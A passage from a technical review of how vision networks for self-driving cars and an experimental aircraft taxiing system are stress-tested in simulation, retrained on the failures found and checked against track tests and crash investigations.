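| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles on the road | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies anywhere | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| ISSU, road obstacles, static | 68.9% | 1.7% |
| ISSU, road obstacles, temporal | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| ISSU, road anomalies, static | 80.7% | 16.9% |
| ISSU, road anomalies, temporal | 91.6% | 20.4% |

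Both methods are close to perfect on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles, so that test can no longer separate good monitors from mediocre ones. But RbA does little better than chance on three of the four ISSU sets, so a low false-alarm rate on one set of roads is weak evidence of a low rate on another. SegmentMeIfYouCan, the older benchmark, is also small, with 412 images in its obstacle track, only 85 of them from night or bad weather, and 100 in its anomaly track.

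SAFe performs much better, but it flags 23.4% of ordinary pixels on PANIC, a test set of 800 pictures. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024), which introduced PANIC, lists 58 unknown categories in it, such as forklifts, electric scooters and recumbent bicycles. Many of these look more like known vehicles than a box on the road does, which may be why they are harder to distinguish from known objects.

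### From pixels to a braking decision

These rates are measured per pixel, so they do not translate directly into misses and false alarms on the road. Suppose a test picture shows a nearby obstacle covering 19,000 pixels and a distant one covering 1,000. A monitor that finds all of the nearby obstacle and none of the distant one has caught 95% of the obstacle pixels but missed half of the obstacles. An early warning would be most useful for the distant obstacle.

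Scoring whole objects instead of pixels can reverse the ranking of methods. CC-SAM2, one of Rai and colleagues' own methods, had the lowest false-positive rate in their comparison on Lost&Found, at 6.2%. Its object-level F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false ones, was only 14.7 out of 100. EAM had the highest F1 score, 46.7, but flagged 93% of ordinary pixels at a 95% detection rate. Choosing a monitor for a braking system would require looking at both measures.

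The way the threshold is set also makes the results optimistic. Setting it at exactly 95% detection requires knowing where the unknown objects in the test pictures are, and that information isn't available to a car on the road. In part of their benchmark, Yan and colleagues use a more realistic procedure, choosing a threshold on one set of scenes with unknown objects and keeping it fixed for the test scenes.

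False alarms also have to be counted over time. At ten pictures a second, a car processes 36,000 pictures an hour, so one false alarm per thousand pictures would mean 36 an hour. Reacting only after several alarms in a row would remove many of these, but it works only if the monitor keeps marking a real obstacle from one picture to the next. Rai and colleagues found that methods that treat each picture separately do this inconsistently. On a consistency scale from 0 to 100, the best method scored 54 on Lost&Found.

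Processing time is a more basic obstacle. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process a picture on a workstation graphics card. A car at 45 mph travels about 155 metres in that time, farther than the distance at which the Uber car first detected the pedestrian. The step that uses SAM 3 takes three quarters of the time, so leaving it out would cut the delay to about 2 seconds, or 39 metres of travel, but would make SAFe somewhat less accurate.

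The step that filters out false alarms can also make detection worse. On the Lost&Found pictures in the Fishyscapes benchmark, the two clean-up steps together improved average precision, another measure of accuracy, but raised the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged from 2.5% to 11%. One possible cause is that SAM 3 sometimes marks part of an obstacle as road, which would give those pixels the lowest score and could hide the obstacle.

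### Describing objects in words

Vision-language networks learn from pictures paired with text, so they can compare part of a picture with any phrase. Open-vocabulary detectors use this to find a class that someone names in a prompt. If one replaced the cow detector, a tester could add "deer" without collecting any pictures of deer. The detector would be limited by its list of prompts instead of its list of training labels, so someone would still have to think of adding deer.

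The measured gains on road obstacles are modest. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) presents VL-Anomaly, which builds on an earlier method, Mask2Anomaly. VL-Anomaly raised a pixel-level anomaly score by 6.4 points, but its F1 score for whole obstacles rose only from 69.8 to 70.1, and the overlap between predicted and true anomalies fell from 60.4 to 59.6. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also tests a CLIP-based method on the SegmentMeIfYouCan data. CLIP is a widely used vision-language network.

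SAFe's prompts name familiar things, such as road and sky, rather than possible obstacles, so it can flag whatever remains as suspicious without having a name for it. This suits a braking system better because there are far fewer ordinary backgrounds than possible obstacles.

### Unknown objects at night and at a distance

Older benchmarks make it hard to see how lighting affects the detection of unknown objects. A survey, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), notes that RoadObstacle21, the data behind the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, covers 31 types of obstacle under 12 combinations of road, light and weather, but labels them all "obstacle". These labels can't be used to check whether a monitor misses dark objects more often than bright ones at night.

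DriveOSS is a step forward because it records real obstacles at night and in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather. Each of its 12,661 frames combines six camera images with a LiDAR scan. The task is to label the LiDAR points, and using the camera images is optional, so the results apply only indirectly to camera-only cars. Yan and colleagues conclude that unseen objects remain a major challenge for current systems, and that good accuracy on known classes does not guarantee good results when unknown ones are present.

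The night part of the test set has two drives and 357 frames. It averages about 120 LiDAR points on unknown objects per frame, compared with about 500 in clear weather, so the night obstacles were probably smaller, farther away or fewer. A detector could score lower at night because of this difference in obstacles rather than the darkness.

A simulator can separate these effects by placing the same object at the same distance by day and by night. It can also include the monitor in the system under test. One search would then look for a solid object that the detector misses and the monitor flags too late for the car to stop. A second would look for an empty road on which the monitor triggers hard braking. Delić and colleagues computed their scores from recorded pictures, and they list connecting the monitor to a vehicle's controls as future work.

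## Repairing detectors with the failures found

A search that finds failures also produces labelled pictures of them, because the scene generator sets the position of every car. The obvious repair is to add these pictures to the training set and retrain the detector, which Dreossi and colleagues call counterexample-guided data augmentation. This usually improves results on scenes like the ones the search found. It is less clear that training on failures improves a detector more than training on the same number of ordinary pictures, and retrained detectors often get worse on other scenes.

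### The SqueezeDet experiment

Standard data augmentation makes altered copies of the training pictures by cropping, flipping or blurring them. The counterexample-guided version adds only new pictures that the current detector gets wrong:

1. The sampler picks a point in the semantic feature space, and the generator renders it.
2. The detector processes the picture. If its precision or recall on that picture is below 75%, the program saves the picture and records its settings in an error table.
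3. When there are enough saved pictures, the detector trains again on the original set plus the new ones.

Engineers can retrain a detector directly on failures that the simulator labels automatically. For simulators that don't supply labels, *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) recommends that engineers label every failure by hand before retraining.

SqueezeDet, trained on 1,500 generated pictures, had a precision and recall of about 98% on 750 ordinary test pictures, but only 62% precision and 74% recall on the failures found by uniform sampling. The second set's scores are lower partly because a picture had to score badly to be included. One extra box in a picture with one car is enough, because it halves the precision. Only about 1% of random pictures were failures.

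Dreossi and colleagues collected 1,500 failures with each of four samplers. They added half of each collection to the training set and kept the other half for testing. These are the results on an equal mix of the four kinds of failure:

| Training pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,500 | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| With standard augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| With failures from uniform sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
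| With failures from Halton sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| With failures from the cross-entropy method | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| With failures kept a minimum distance apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |

Averaged over all the sets of failures, adding failures to the training set raised precision by 14 to 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for standard augmentation. Recall rose by 14 or 15 points with three of the samplers but by only 6 with the cross-entropy method. That smaller gain is a serious drawback for a braking system, because lower recall means more missed cars.

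The experiment lacks an important control, a detector trained with 750 extra random pictures. Cropped and blurred copies contain no new cars or roads, so the failures had an advantage over them just by being new. The test also favours any retrained network, because the researchers chose test pictures that had defeated one particular network. Retraining that network from a different random start would probably have corrected some of its errors on them.

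### Error tables

An error table has one row for each failure and one column for each feature of the scene. Some features are settings that the sampler chose, such as position and brightness. Others describe the resulting scene, such as the colour of a car or the direction it faces. An engineer can use the table to look for causes of the failures, and VERIFAI can use it during a search to guide the sampler.

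For features with no natural order, Dreossi and colleagues count how often each combination occurs among the failures. Of 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and other cars facing the camera. From this they conclude that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. But 13 is only 2.6% of the failures, and the table doesn't show how often the same combination appeared in pictures the detector got right. If 2.6% of all the pictures contained it, the combination would be unrelated to failure.

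For ordered features, they use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failures are most spread out:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \sum_i \bigl(w \cdot (m_i - \bar{m})\bigr)^2$$

Here mᵢ contains the settings of the i-th failure and m̄ is their average. Each feature has a number in v, called its loading.

Dreossi and colleagues interpret these loadings in two incompatible ways. They first state that a small loading means the detector is sensitive to the feature, while a large one marks a "don't care" feature, which can take any value without affecting the failure. But in their first example, they conclude that the detector is sensitive to the first car's sideways position (0.74), brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44) because these loadings are high. In a later experiment, the loadings are 0.77 for sideways position, 0.44 for brightness, 0.33 for contrast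 and 0.28 for sharpness, and they conclude that the detector is more sensitive to changes in the image than to where the cars stand. This conclusion fits the original rule but contradicts their reading of the first example.

The analysis includes only failures, so it can't establish either reading. Failures may be spread widely across the road simply because the sampler put cars everywhere. Finding out whether position matters requires comparing failure rates at different positions, which can't be calculated without the successes.

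The tables can still be useful without a correct explanation. Dreossi and colleagues retrained SqueezeDet with 250 pictures generated using the table. Its precision and recall on the mixed failures were 76.6% and 88.1%, about the same as after retraining with 750 failures from uniform sampling.

### Repeating the loop

A retrained detector has failures of its own, so one can search again. Dreossi and colleagues did this with uniform sampling. In each round they trained four networks with different numbers of new failures, picked the best one and collected its failures for the next round. The table gives the precision of the best network from each round:

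| Network | Ordinary test set | Failures of the original network | Failures of the round 1 network | Failures of the round 2 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | – | – |
| Round 1 | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | – |
| Round 2 | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| Round 3 | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

Collecting the first set of failures took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26. The researchers stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They call this growing difficulty an "informal, empirical measure of increasing assurance" in the detector.

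If the sets were of similar size, the failure rate roughly halved in each round, while accuracy on the ordinary test set rose. But a uniform sampler's search time measures the failure rate only indirectly. Testing 10,000 random pictures would estimate it directly, with a known margin of error and regardless of the computer's speed. Either measurement covers only scenes that the generator can make from its 35 backgrounds and 36 cars. The fourth search was stopped before it finished, and it may have found some failures by then.

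The remaining failures were rarer but no less severe. The precision of successive networks, each measured on its own new failures, fell from 69.6% to 59.2% and then to 53.1%.

Some old failures also came back. The other three networks from round 3 had a precision of only 71% to 75% on the original network's failures, hardly better than the original, even though their training sets included hundreds of pictures of that kind. The round 2 network had reached 86.5%. Choosing the best of four networks hides these weaker results, and a developer who trained only one would have had no reason to expect the best result.

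### The cow detector after retraining

SqueezeDet's scores are for single pictures, with no vehicle involved. Dreossi and colleagues also tried to repair the cow detector in the driving simulator, where they could check whether the car stopped. They added misclassified pictures to the training set and trained the network with two different loss functions. The car still hit the cow with both versions, although each reached about 92% accuracy on the validation pictures.

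With the retrained networks, the car still hit the cow, but more slowly, because the networks detected the cow earlier. The specification requires only that the car never reach the cow's position, so fast and slow collisions count equally as failures. To see partial progress, a developer would also have to record the impact speed.

The experiment may have been a weak test of retraining, since it seems to have added very few pictures. In a related test, the accuracies on the set of failures include 0.11, 0.67, 0.77 and 0.89. These are all ninths (if 0.777… was cut off after two digits instead of rounded), which suggests that the set had nine pictures. This fits the roughly ten mistakes that the original network made on its validation pictures. Nine pictures among roughly 800 would have little effect on the network's training.

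The related test used the hinge loss

$$\ell(\hat{y}) = \max\bigl(0,\ k + \max_{i \neq l} \hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_l\bigr)$$

where l is the correct class and ŷᵢ is the network's confidence in class i. A negative k forgives mistakes made with low confidence. At k = −0.1, a wrong answer costs nothing unless the network prefers it to the right one by more than 0.1. Accuracy on the failures was then 0.89, but accuracy on the ordinary test set was 0.50.

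Dreossi and colleagues describe this result as a gain on failures with a loss of ordinary accuracy, and call it very preliminary. It looks more like the network had learned almost nothing. Its log-loss, a measure of how far its confidence levels are from the truth, was 0.70 on the ordinary set, about the same as the 0.69 for a network that always assigns 50% to each class. Such a network can classify most of the failures correctly if it slightly favours the class that the original network had wrongly rejected.

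### Finding TaxiNet's failures

A fuller attempt at repair involved TaxiNet, which Păsăreanu and colleagues also studied. This experimental Boeing system steers a taxiing plane using a camera on its right wing. A neural network estimates the plane's sideways distance from the centreline, called the cross-track error (CTE), and the angle between the plane's heading and the centreline. A simple hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer the plane.

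Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested it with VERIFAI and the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing's requirement was that the plane stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many of the tests started the plane up to 8 metres away from the line, so the researchers gave it ten seconds to get there:

$$\varphi = F_{[0,10]}\, G\,(|\mathrm{CTE}| \leq 1.5)$$

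In the first ten seconds, the plane comes within 1.5 metres of the line, and it stays that close for the rest of the 30-second run.

The search varied the plane's starting position and heading, which took three variables, and the time of day, rainfall and cloud type, from clear to stormy. A Scenic program drew times between 6 am and 6 pm and positions up to 2,000 metres along the runway, and excluded impossible combinations such as rain from a clear sky. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

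They didn't need a clever sampler. In more than 4,000 random runs, the plane met the requirement only 55% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs it left the runway entirely. VERIFAI stored the settings and robustness value of every run, including the successful ones. Plotting robustness against each variable revealed three problems:

- TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the dim light of early morning.
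- The plane veered off the runway about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along it. A second runway crosses there, hiding both the centreline and the edge markings.
- With no clouds, performance was poor at 2 to 3 pm, although the picture was bright and clear. Dark clouds made it better at that hour, whereas at 8 am they made it much worse.

TaxiNet did very well at noon, so brightness couldn't explain the afternoon failures. The researchers compared the pictures and noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. To test whether the shadow caused the failures, they varied only the time of day under a clear sky, once normally and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Without shadows, the large afternoon swings in TaxiNet's performance disappeared.

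This is better evidence than a pattern in an error table, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect went away. They checked the controller in a similar way, by rerunning the failing cases with the true values in place of the network's estimates. The plane always met the requirement, so the network's errors caused every failure.

### Retraining TaxiNet

For the repair, Fremont and colleagues first made a completely new training set by sampling from the Scenic program they had used for testing. They made a second set with Halton sampling and a third with extra pictures from the runway intersection and the start of the runway, where the retrained networks still had trouble. All three sets were the same size as Boeing's.

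| Training pictures | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the two weak areas | 86% | 0.5% |

The dependence on time of day and clouds disappeared with the new random and Halton scenes. Most of the gain therefore came from broad training, without selecting failures. The new pictures also came from the same program as the tests, which helped, so the 82% result is weak evidence of performance at other airports.

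The last network did better near the intersection, although the plane still typically strayed several metres from the line there. The network did worse elsewhere on the runway than the networks trained on random or Halton scenes. Fremont and colleagues suggest a larger training set might help. More data may not be enough at the intersection, because an image in which the markings are hidden may not contain the information the network needs.

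Their appendix includes the comparison that the SqueezeDet study lacks. They took the network that had reached 82%, added 20% more pictures of one kind and continued training:

| Added pictures | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random scenes | 85% |
| Scenes from the failure-prone areas that the cross-entropy method had found | 82% |
| Scenes from the intersection only | 73% |

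Training on ordinary pictures worked best, and training on pictures of the worst problem made the system worse overall. This was one network and one task, and chance in training could explain a difference of a few points, but it is unlikely to explain the drop from 82% to 73%. The result is a strong reason not to assume that failures are the best training material. Fremont and colleagues also say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype never meant for deployment.

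In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) had more success with mined failures. They estimated the set of starting states from which TaxiNet would eventually steer the plane off the runway, then collected pictures from inside that set. This selects pictures by their consequences rather than by the size of the network's error. Some large errors were harmless, while some small ones grew until the plane left the runway.

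Chakraborty and colleagues added the pictures to the original training data, with extra copies to give them more weight in training. Retraining shrank the unsafe set by 20%. At an airport that had supplied none of the new pictures, the network's prediction error fell by 10%. But in one part of the state space at that airport, the retrained controller was worse than the old one. It also still failed where another runway merged from the right, a situation the added pictures had not covered. They warn that retraining can introduce new failure modes and say the search has to be repeated afterwards.

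A monitor that detects images likely to lead to failure and slows the plane down shrank the unsafe set by 42% without any retraining.

### Recent evidence from driving

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, make the best recent case for targeting training at failures. They studied models that turn camera pictures and a navigation instruction directly into a driving path. They inserted a parked vehicle, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it, into reconstructions of real streets, and grouped these scenes by how much time the car had to react. After each round of training, they added the most new scenes to the groups with the highest failure rates.

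After five rounds, the collision-free rate of one model, ReCogDrive, had risen from 39% to 77% on streets it had not trained on. In a comparison with equal amounts of training, it reached 75% when the researchers updated the failure rates after every round and 72% when they kept using the first round's rates. Spreading new scenes evenly or at random gave about 69%. Targeting with updated rates added about six points, unlike in the TaxiNet appendix. One likely reason is that every group still received some new scenes and the training also included ordinary driving.

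Most of the model's gain in score came from slowing down before the parked vehicle, as the program that supplied the training examples always did. The rate at which it braked harder after the pedestrian appeared rose only from 4.5% to 18.5%. The model had mainly learned a cautious habit that helps in this scenario but would not help with a pedestrian who appears somewhere else.

The collision-free rate, Luo and colleagues' main measure, can also be misleading. Half of their training scenes had the parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When they left these out and trained only on missed pedestrians, the collision-free rate rose to 94% because the model learned to brake indiscriminately. On empty roads, it made only a third as much progress as the version trained on both kinds of scene.

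Better plans did not always produce better driving either. A second model, AutoVLA, improved from 26% to 58% when the researchers scored its plans at fixed points along a recorded drive. When it controlled the simulated car, its collision rate rose from 36% to 75%. Further training, in which the model's driving affected the situations it faced next, reduced the collision rate to 12%. As with the cow detector, only a test of the whole vehicle could show whether the repair had worked.

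### Forgetting

Retraining a detector to fix one failure can cause others, because it changes weights that the network also uses for other inputs. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), which used real pictures, fine-tuning a segmentation network on night, snow, rain and fog overwrote what it had learned from good conditions. Training on good and bad conditions together gave slightly better results than separate networks. *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (2025) reports the same problem when a detector learns new classes. Adding deer to the cow detector could therefore make it worse at detecting cows, unless the old pictures stay in the training set.

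Researchers usually mix the original training images with the failures when they retrain a detector, as Chakraborty and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both did. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) found that detectors trained on a mix of real and synthetic images, including night scenes, did well in both normal and difficult conditions.

A detector trained on generated failures may also learn the visual style of the generator. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) trained detectors on artificial fog and then fine-tuned them on real pictures. At the standard learning rate, the artificial fog hurt performance on real data. A rate ten times higher reduced the harm and produced a small gain of up to 0.0117 in mAP, on a scale from 0 to 1. Detectors trained on three quarters as many pictures, but with mixed fog densities, did about as well as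 those trained on the full number with a single density.

A repair that helps overall can still break things that used to work. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) reports results on 658 difficult scenes after training aimed at a driving model's failures. The model passed 93 scenes it had failed before and failed 20 it had passed before. An average score would show only the net gain of 73.

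## Whether failures found in simulation occur in the real world

Most of the failures and repairs described so far happened in a simulator or on altered pictures, so whether they apply to real roads depends on how closely those pictures match what a camera would record. A mismatch can cause spurious failures, which happen only in the generated pictures. For example, a detector that has learned to look for the dark shadow under real cars might miss a car pasted into a picture without one. A mismatch can also hide failures that happen on real roads. A detector that loses the car ahead in the glare of a low sun can pass low-sun tests in a simulator that leaves out glare.

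Spurious failures, which occur only in simulation, waste engineers' time, and retraining on them can make a detector worse on real pictures. Hidden failures, which occur only in the real world, are more dangerous because engineers have no reason to investigate them. They are also harder to measure. Engineers can check a reported failure by rebuilding its scene in the real world, but to find hidden failures they have to rebuild scenes that passed in simulation, and there are usually far more of those.

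### Why perception suffers more than planning

A simulator can supply a planner's input exactly, since it is a list of objects with their positions and speeds, but a detector's input is an image in which every pixel value depends on surfaces, light, the lens and the sensor. A rendered image can look right to a person and still contain errors that affect a detector, even though these errors, unlike adversarial perturbations, are not chosen to fool the network.

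For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test self-driving systems at nine companies in six countries. The participants judged simulators by their purpose, so one that is good enough for planning may be unsuitable for perception. Two of them named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as effects that are costly or difficult to reproduce. Some companies hope to get better images from 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. Participants said the method still doesn't reproduce materials, reflections and objects that change shape well.

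One participant warned that dangerous scenarios produced by optimisation can become unrealistic. This is a particular worry for active sampling, which favours low-scoring scenarios, because a flaw in the renderer can lower a score just as a real weakness in the detector can.

Another participant pointed out that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on a vehicle's computer. A search on the original network would then test a slightly different detector from the one on the road, even if the simulated images were perfectly realistic.

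The interviews record the experience and opinions of nine participants, seven of whom were existing contacts of the researchers or their industry partners. They are good evidence of what engineers distrust, but they don't measure what share of simulated failures is spurious.

### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

To estimate that share, one has to run the same scenes in a simulator and in the real world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They recorded the site's streets with LiDAR and cameras and built a 3D copy for the simulator. In the test, a car running Baidu's Apollo software turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. A Scenic program varied three quantities:

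- the delay before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds)
- the distance the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres)
- the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds)

The specification was

$$\varphi = G\,(\mathrm{dist}(t) > 2.5)$$

where dist is the distance in metres between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a violation from the front is a collision or very close to one. VERIFAI sampled 1,294 scenes from the program, and 2% of them violated the specification.

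The researchers plotted the robustness values and picked seven scenes by eye. Two had failed in simulation. Three had passed but were close to failing scenes, which the table calls marginal. The last two had passed and so had the scenes around them. On the track, a motor and pulley pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The team repeated each scene two to five times, for 23 runs in all:

| Scene | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Track violations |
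|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight runs that simulation had predicted to be unsafe, five (62.5%) violated the specification on the track. Of the 15 predicted to be safe, 14 (93.3%) satisfied it. One violation was a collision. The car braked, then repeatedly inched forward until it hit the stationary dummy.

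### What 23 runs can support

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 24% to 91% for the first share and 68% to almost 100% for the second. But repeated runs of one scene are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Comparing the seven scenes is safer. The two that had failed in simulation also had the highest violation rates on the track. If simulation and track results were unrelated, those two would rank highest about once in 21 tries. The study is therefore decent evidence that simulation helps to choose track tests, but it can't provide a reliable transfer rate.

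The track tests provide even less evidence about hidden failures, which are scenes that pass in simulation but would fail on the track. The two scenes with safe surroundings had no violations in five track runs, but five clean runs would still happen 5% of the time if the true violation rate were 45%. Hidden failures could also matter even if they were rare. About 1,270 of the simulated scenes passed, and if 2% of those would fail on the track, there would be as many hidden failures as failures the search found.

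The 62.5% figure can't be applied to a camera that misses a car at dusk, because Apollo was detecting obstacles with LiDAR and the search did not vary the lighting. Perception also caused only one of the six violations, the collision, in which Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. After replaying the track data, Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the others to planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path.

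A scene that fails in simulation can also fail on the track for a different reason. The "Unsafe 1" scene failed on the track once because of perception and once because of planning. The published causes cover only the track runs, so it is unclear which cause, if either, also explains the simulated failure.

Some of the scatter on the track came from the equipment. The pulley had no suitable automatic trigger, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To separate such errors from the simulator's, the researchers simulated the settings actually achieved in four track runs, five times each. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two paths and gives a metre and a second equal weight. Real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 units, while repeats of the same simulation differed by about 1 to 4. The simulated car turned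 more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight slope imprecisely.

If this deviation had a small enough bound, passing in simulation would guarantee passing on the track. As a rough illustration, if the real car never strayed more than 5 metres from its simulated path, a simulated distance of more than 7.5 metres would ensure more than 2.5 metres on the track. The simulated distance did not reach 7.5 metres in any of the seven scenes, and Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator was not yet accurate enough for guarantees.

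### Checking whether the network uses the same evidence

A network can also give the same answer to a real and a synthetic picture for different reasons. It might steer by the lane markings in a photograph and by the edge of the sky in the synthetic copy. Its success in the simulator would then tell a tester little about what it will do when real lane markings are worn. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, propose a test for this:

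1. Take a real photograph and a synthetic picture of the same scene from the same camera position.
2. For each picture, search for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount.
3. Record how much each pixel changed. The resulting map shows which parts of the picture the output depends on.
4. Average each map over a 16 × 16 grid and compute the mean squared difference between the two:

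$$D = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\left(M_{\mathrm{real},p} - M_{\mathrm{synthetic},p}\right)^2$$

A small D means the network relied on similar parts of both pictures. A second version of the measure groups the map by type of object, such as road, pole or sky, to show where the difference is.

The researchers tested three networks, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines, on 96 photographs from the driving dataset KITTI and synthetic copies made by ten image generators. Agreement between a network's outputs for a photograph and its copy was almost useless as a guide to whether the network had used the same evidence for both. The rank correlation between this agreement and D was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. It would have been close to −1 if similar outputs implied similar evidence.

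Of the 2,880 combinations of picture, generator and network, 426 (14.8%) looked faithful by appearance and output but had a high mismatch in evidence. "High" is relative to the other pictures in the benchmark, so this figure isn't the share of simulated results that are untrustworthy. If the ranking by evidence were unrelated to the ranking by appearance and output, about 13.5% of combinations would fall in this group by chance.

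A low correlation could also mean that D measures nothing useful, so Safaei and colleagues tested D on a case where they knew the answer. They retrained one copy of the steering network to read the angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the picture, and another copy to ignore the patch and use the road. They set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output. D was 2.1 times as large for the copy that used the patch, and its map was concentrated on the patch.

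This planted-cue test is good evidence that the method can detect a change of mechanism in the steering network, but a similar test did not work for the other two networks. Maps recomputed with a different standard technique agreed well with the originals for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but barely for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). So none of the three networks has both a successful planted-cue test and agreement between the techniques.

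The benchmark does not include an object detector or compare lighting conditions. Safaei and colleagues recommend the method as a screen that flags mismatches for closer inspection, without treating a match as proof of safety. It takes about a second per map on one graphics card. But it needs a matching real photograph for every synthetic picture, and a falsifier mostly produces scenes that nobody has photographed, so the method is better suited to checking a scene generator on known roads before the search begins.

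### Braking tests in darkness

Physical tests avoid the rendering problem. The US braking standard, FMVSS 127, covers distance through its 62 mph requirement and lighting through its darkness requirement. Cars must also brake automatically for an imminent crash with a vehicle at up to 90 mph and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, according to National Law Review. At 7 metres per second squared, the braking limit of the Uber car in Tempe, a car needs about 55 metres to stop from 62 mph. The system therefore has to detect a stationary vehicle from at least that far away, which is near the far end of the range that Dreossi and colleagues searched in the Simulink study.

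The low-light problems the regulator cites come from preliminary tests of 2025 car models, according to CollisionWeek. Because the tests used real cars, rendering artifacts can't have caused the problems, though some may have causes other than the cameras.

The standard has been final since 2024, but carmakers do not have to comply with it yet. An industry group challenged it in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month. The main deadline remains September 2029 until the agency adopts a proposal to extend it. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes the later deadline as settled, but the document it cites is a notice of proposed rulemaking. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add checks that a braking system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver. Land Line quotes the agency's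 concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles under the current timeline.

### Crashes in glare and dust

Crash investigations provide another outside check. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) stepped up its investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that the agency was examining nine incidents in poor visibility, one of them fatal, and possible links to six more crashes. The conditions included glare and dust. In many of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

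Tesla's cars have a program meant to detect when camera visibility is poor, a task related to detecting unfamiliar objects, as the monitors do. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, this program either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla later updated the program and, in its own analysis, concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time.

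The investigation is now an engineering analysis, a step NHTSA must take before it can seek a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an article about an October 2026 crash, describes the analysis as still under way.

These cases show that camera-based systems fail to detect vehicles on real roads in the kinds of light that are hardest to render. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate without knowing how often the system drove safely through similar glare. Limits in Tesla's data may also have led to under-reporting, according to NHTSA, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

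Real crashes in which perception software missed the vehicle ahead could be useful for testing simulators. If a team rebuilt one in simulation and the same software detected the vehicle, the rendering would probably be leaving out something that contributed to the real failure. The team would need the original camera recordings and the software version that was running at the time.

### What track tests and searches each miss

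A track test uses the car's real lens, headlights, brakes and onboard computer. It can therefore reveal glare on a dirty windscreen or a delay in the compressed network. A search in simulation can find these problems only if someone has modelled them. However, track tests cover few scenes. At GoMentum, about eight people spent half a day setting up and another half-day on roughly 25 runs. At that pace, running all 1,294 simulated scenes once would take about 52 half-days.

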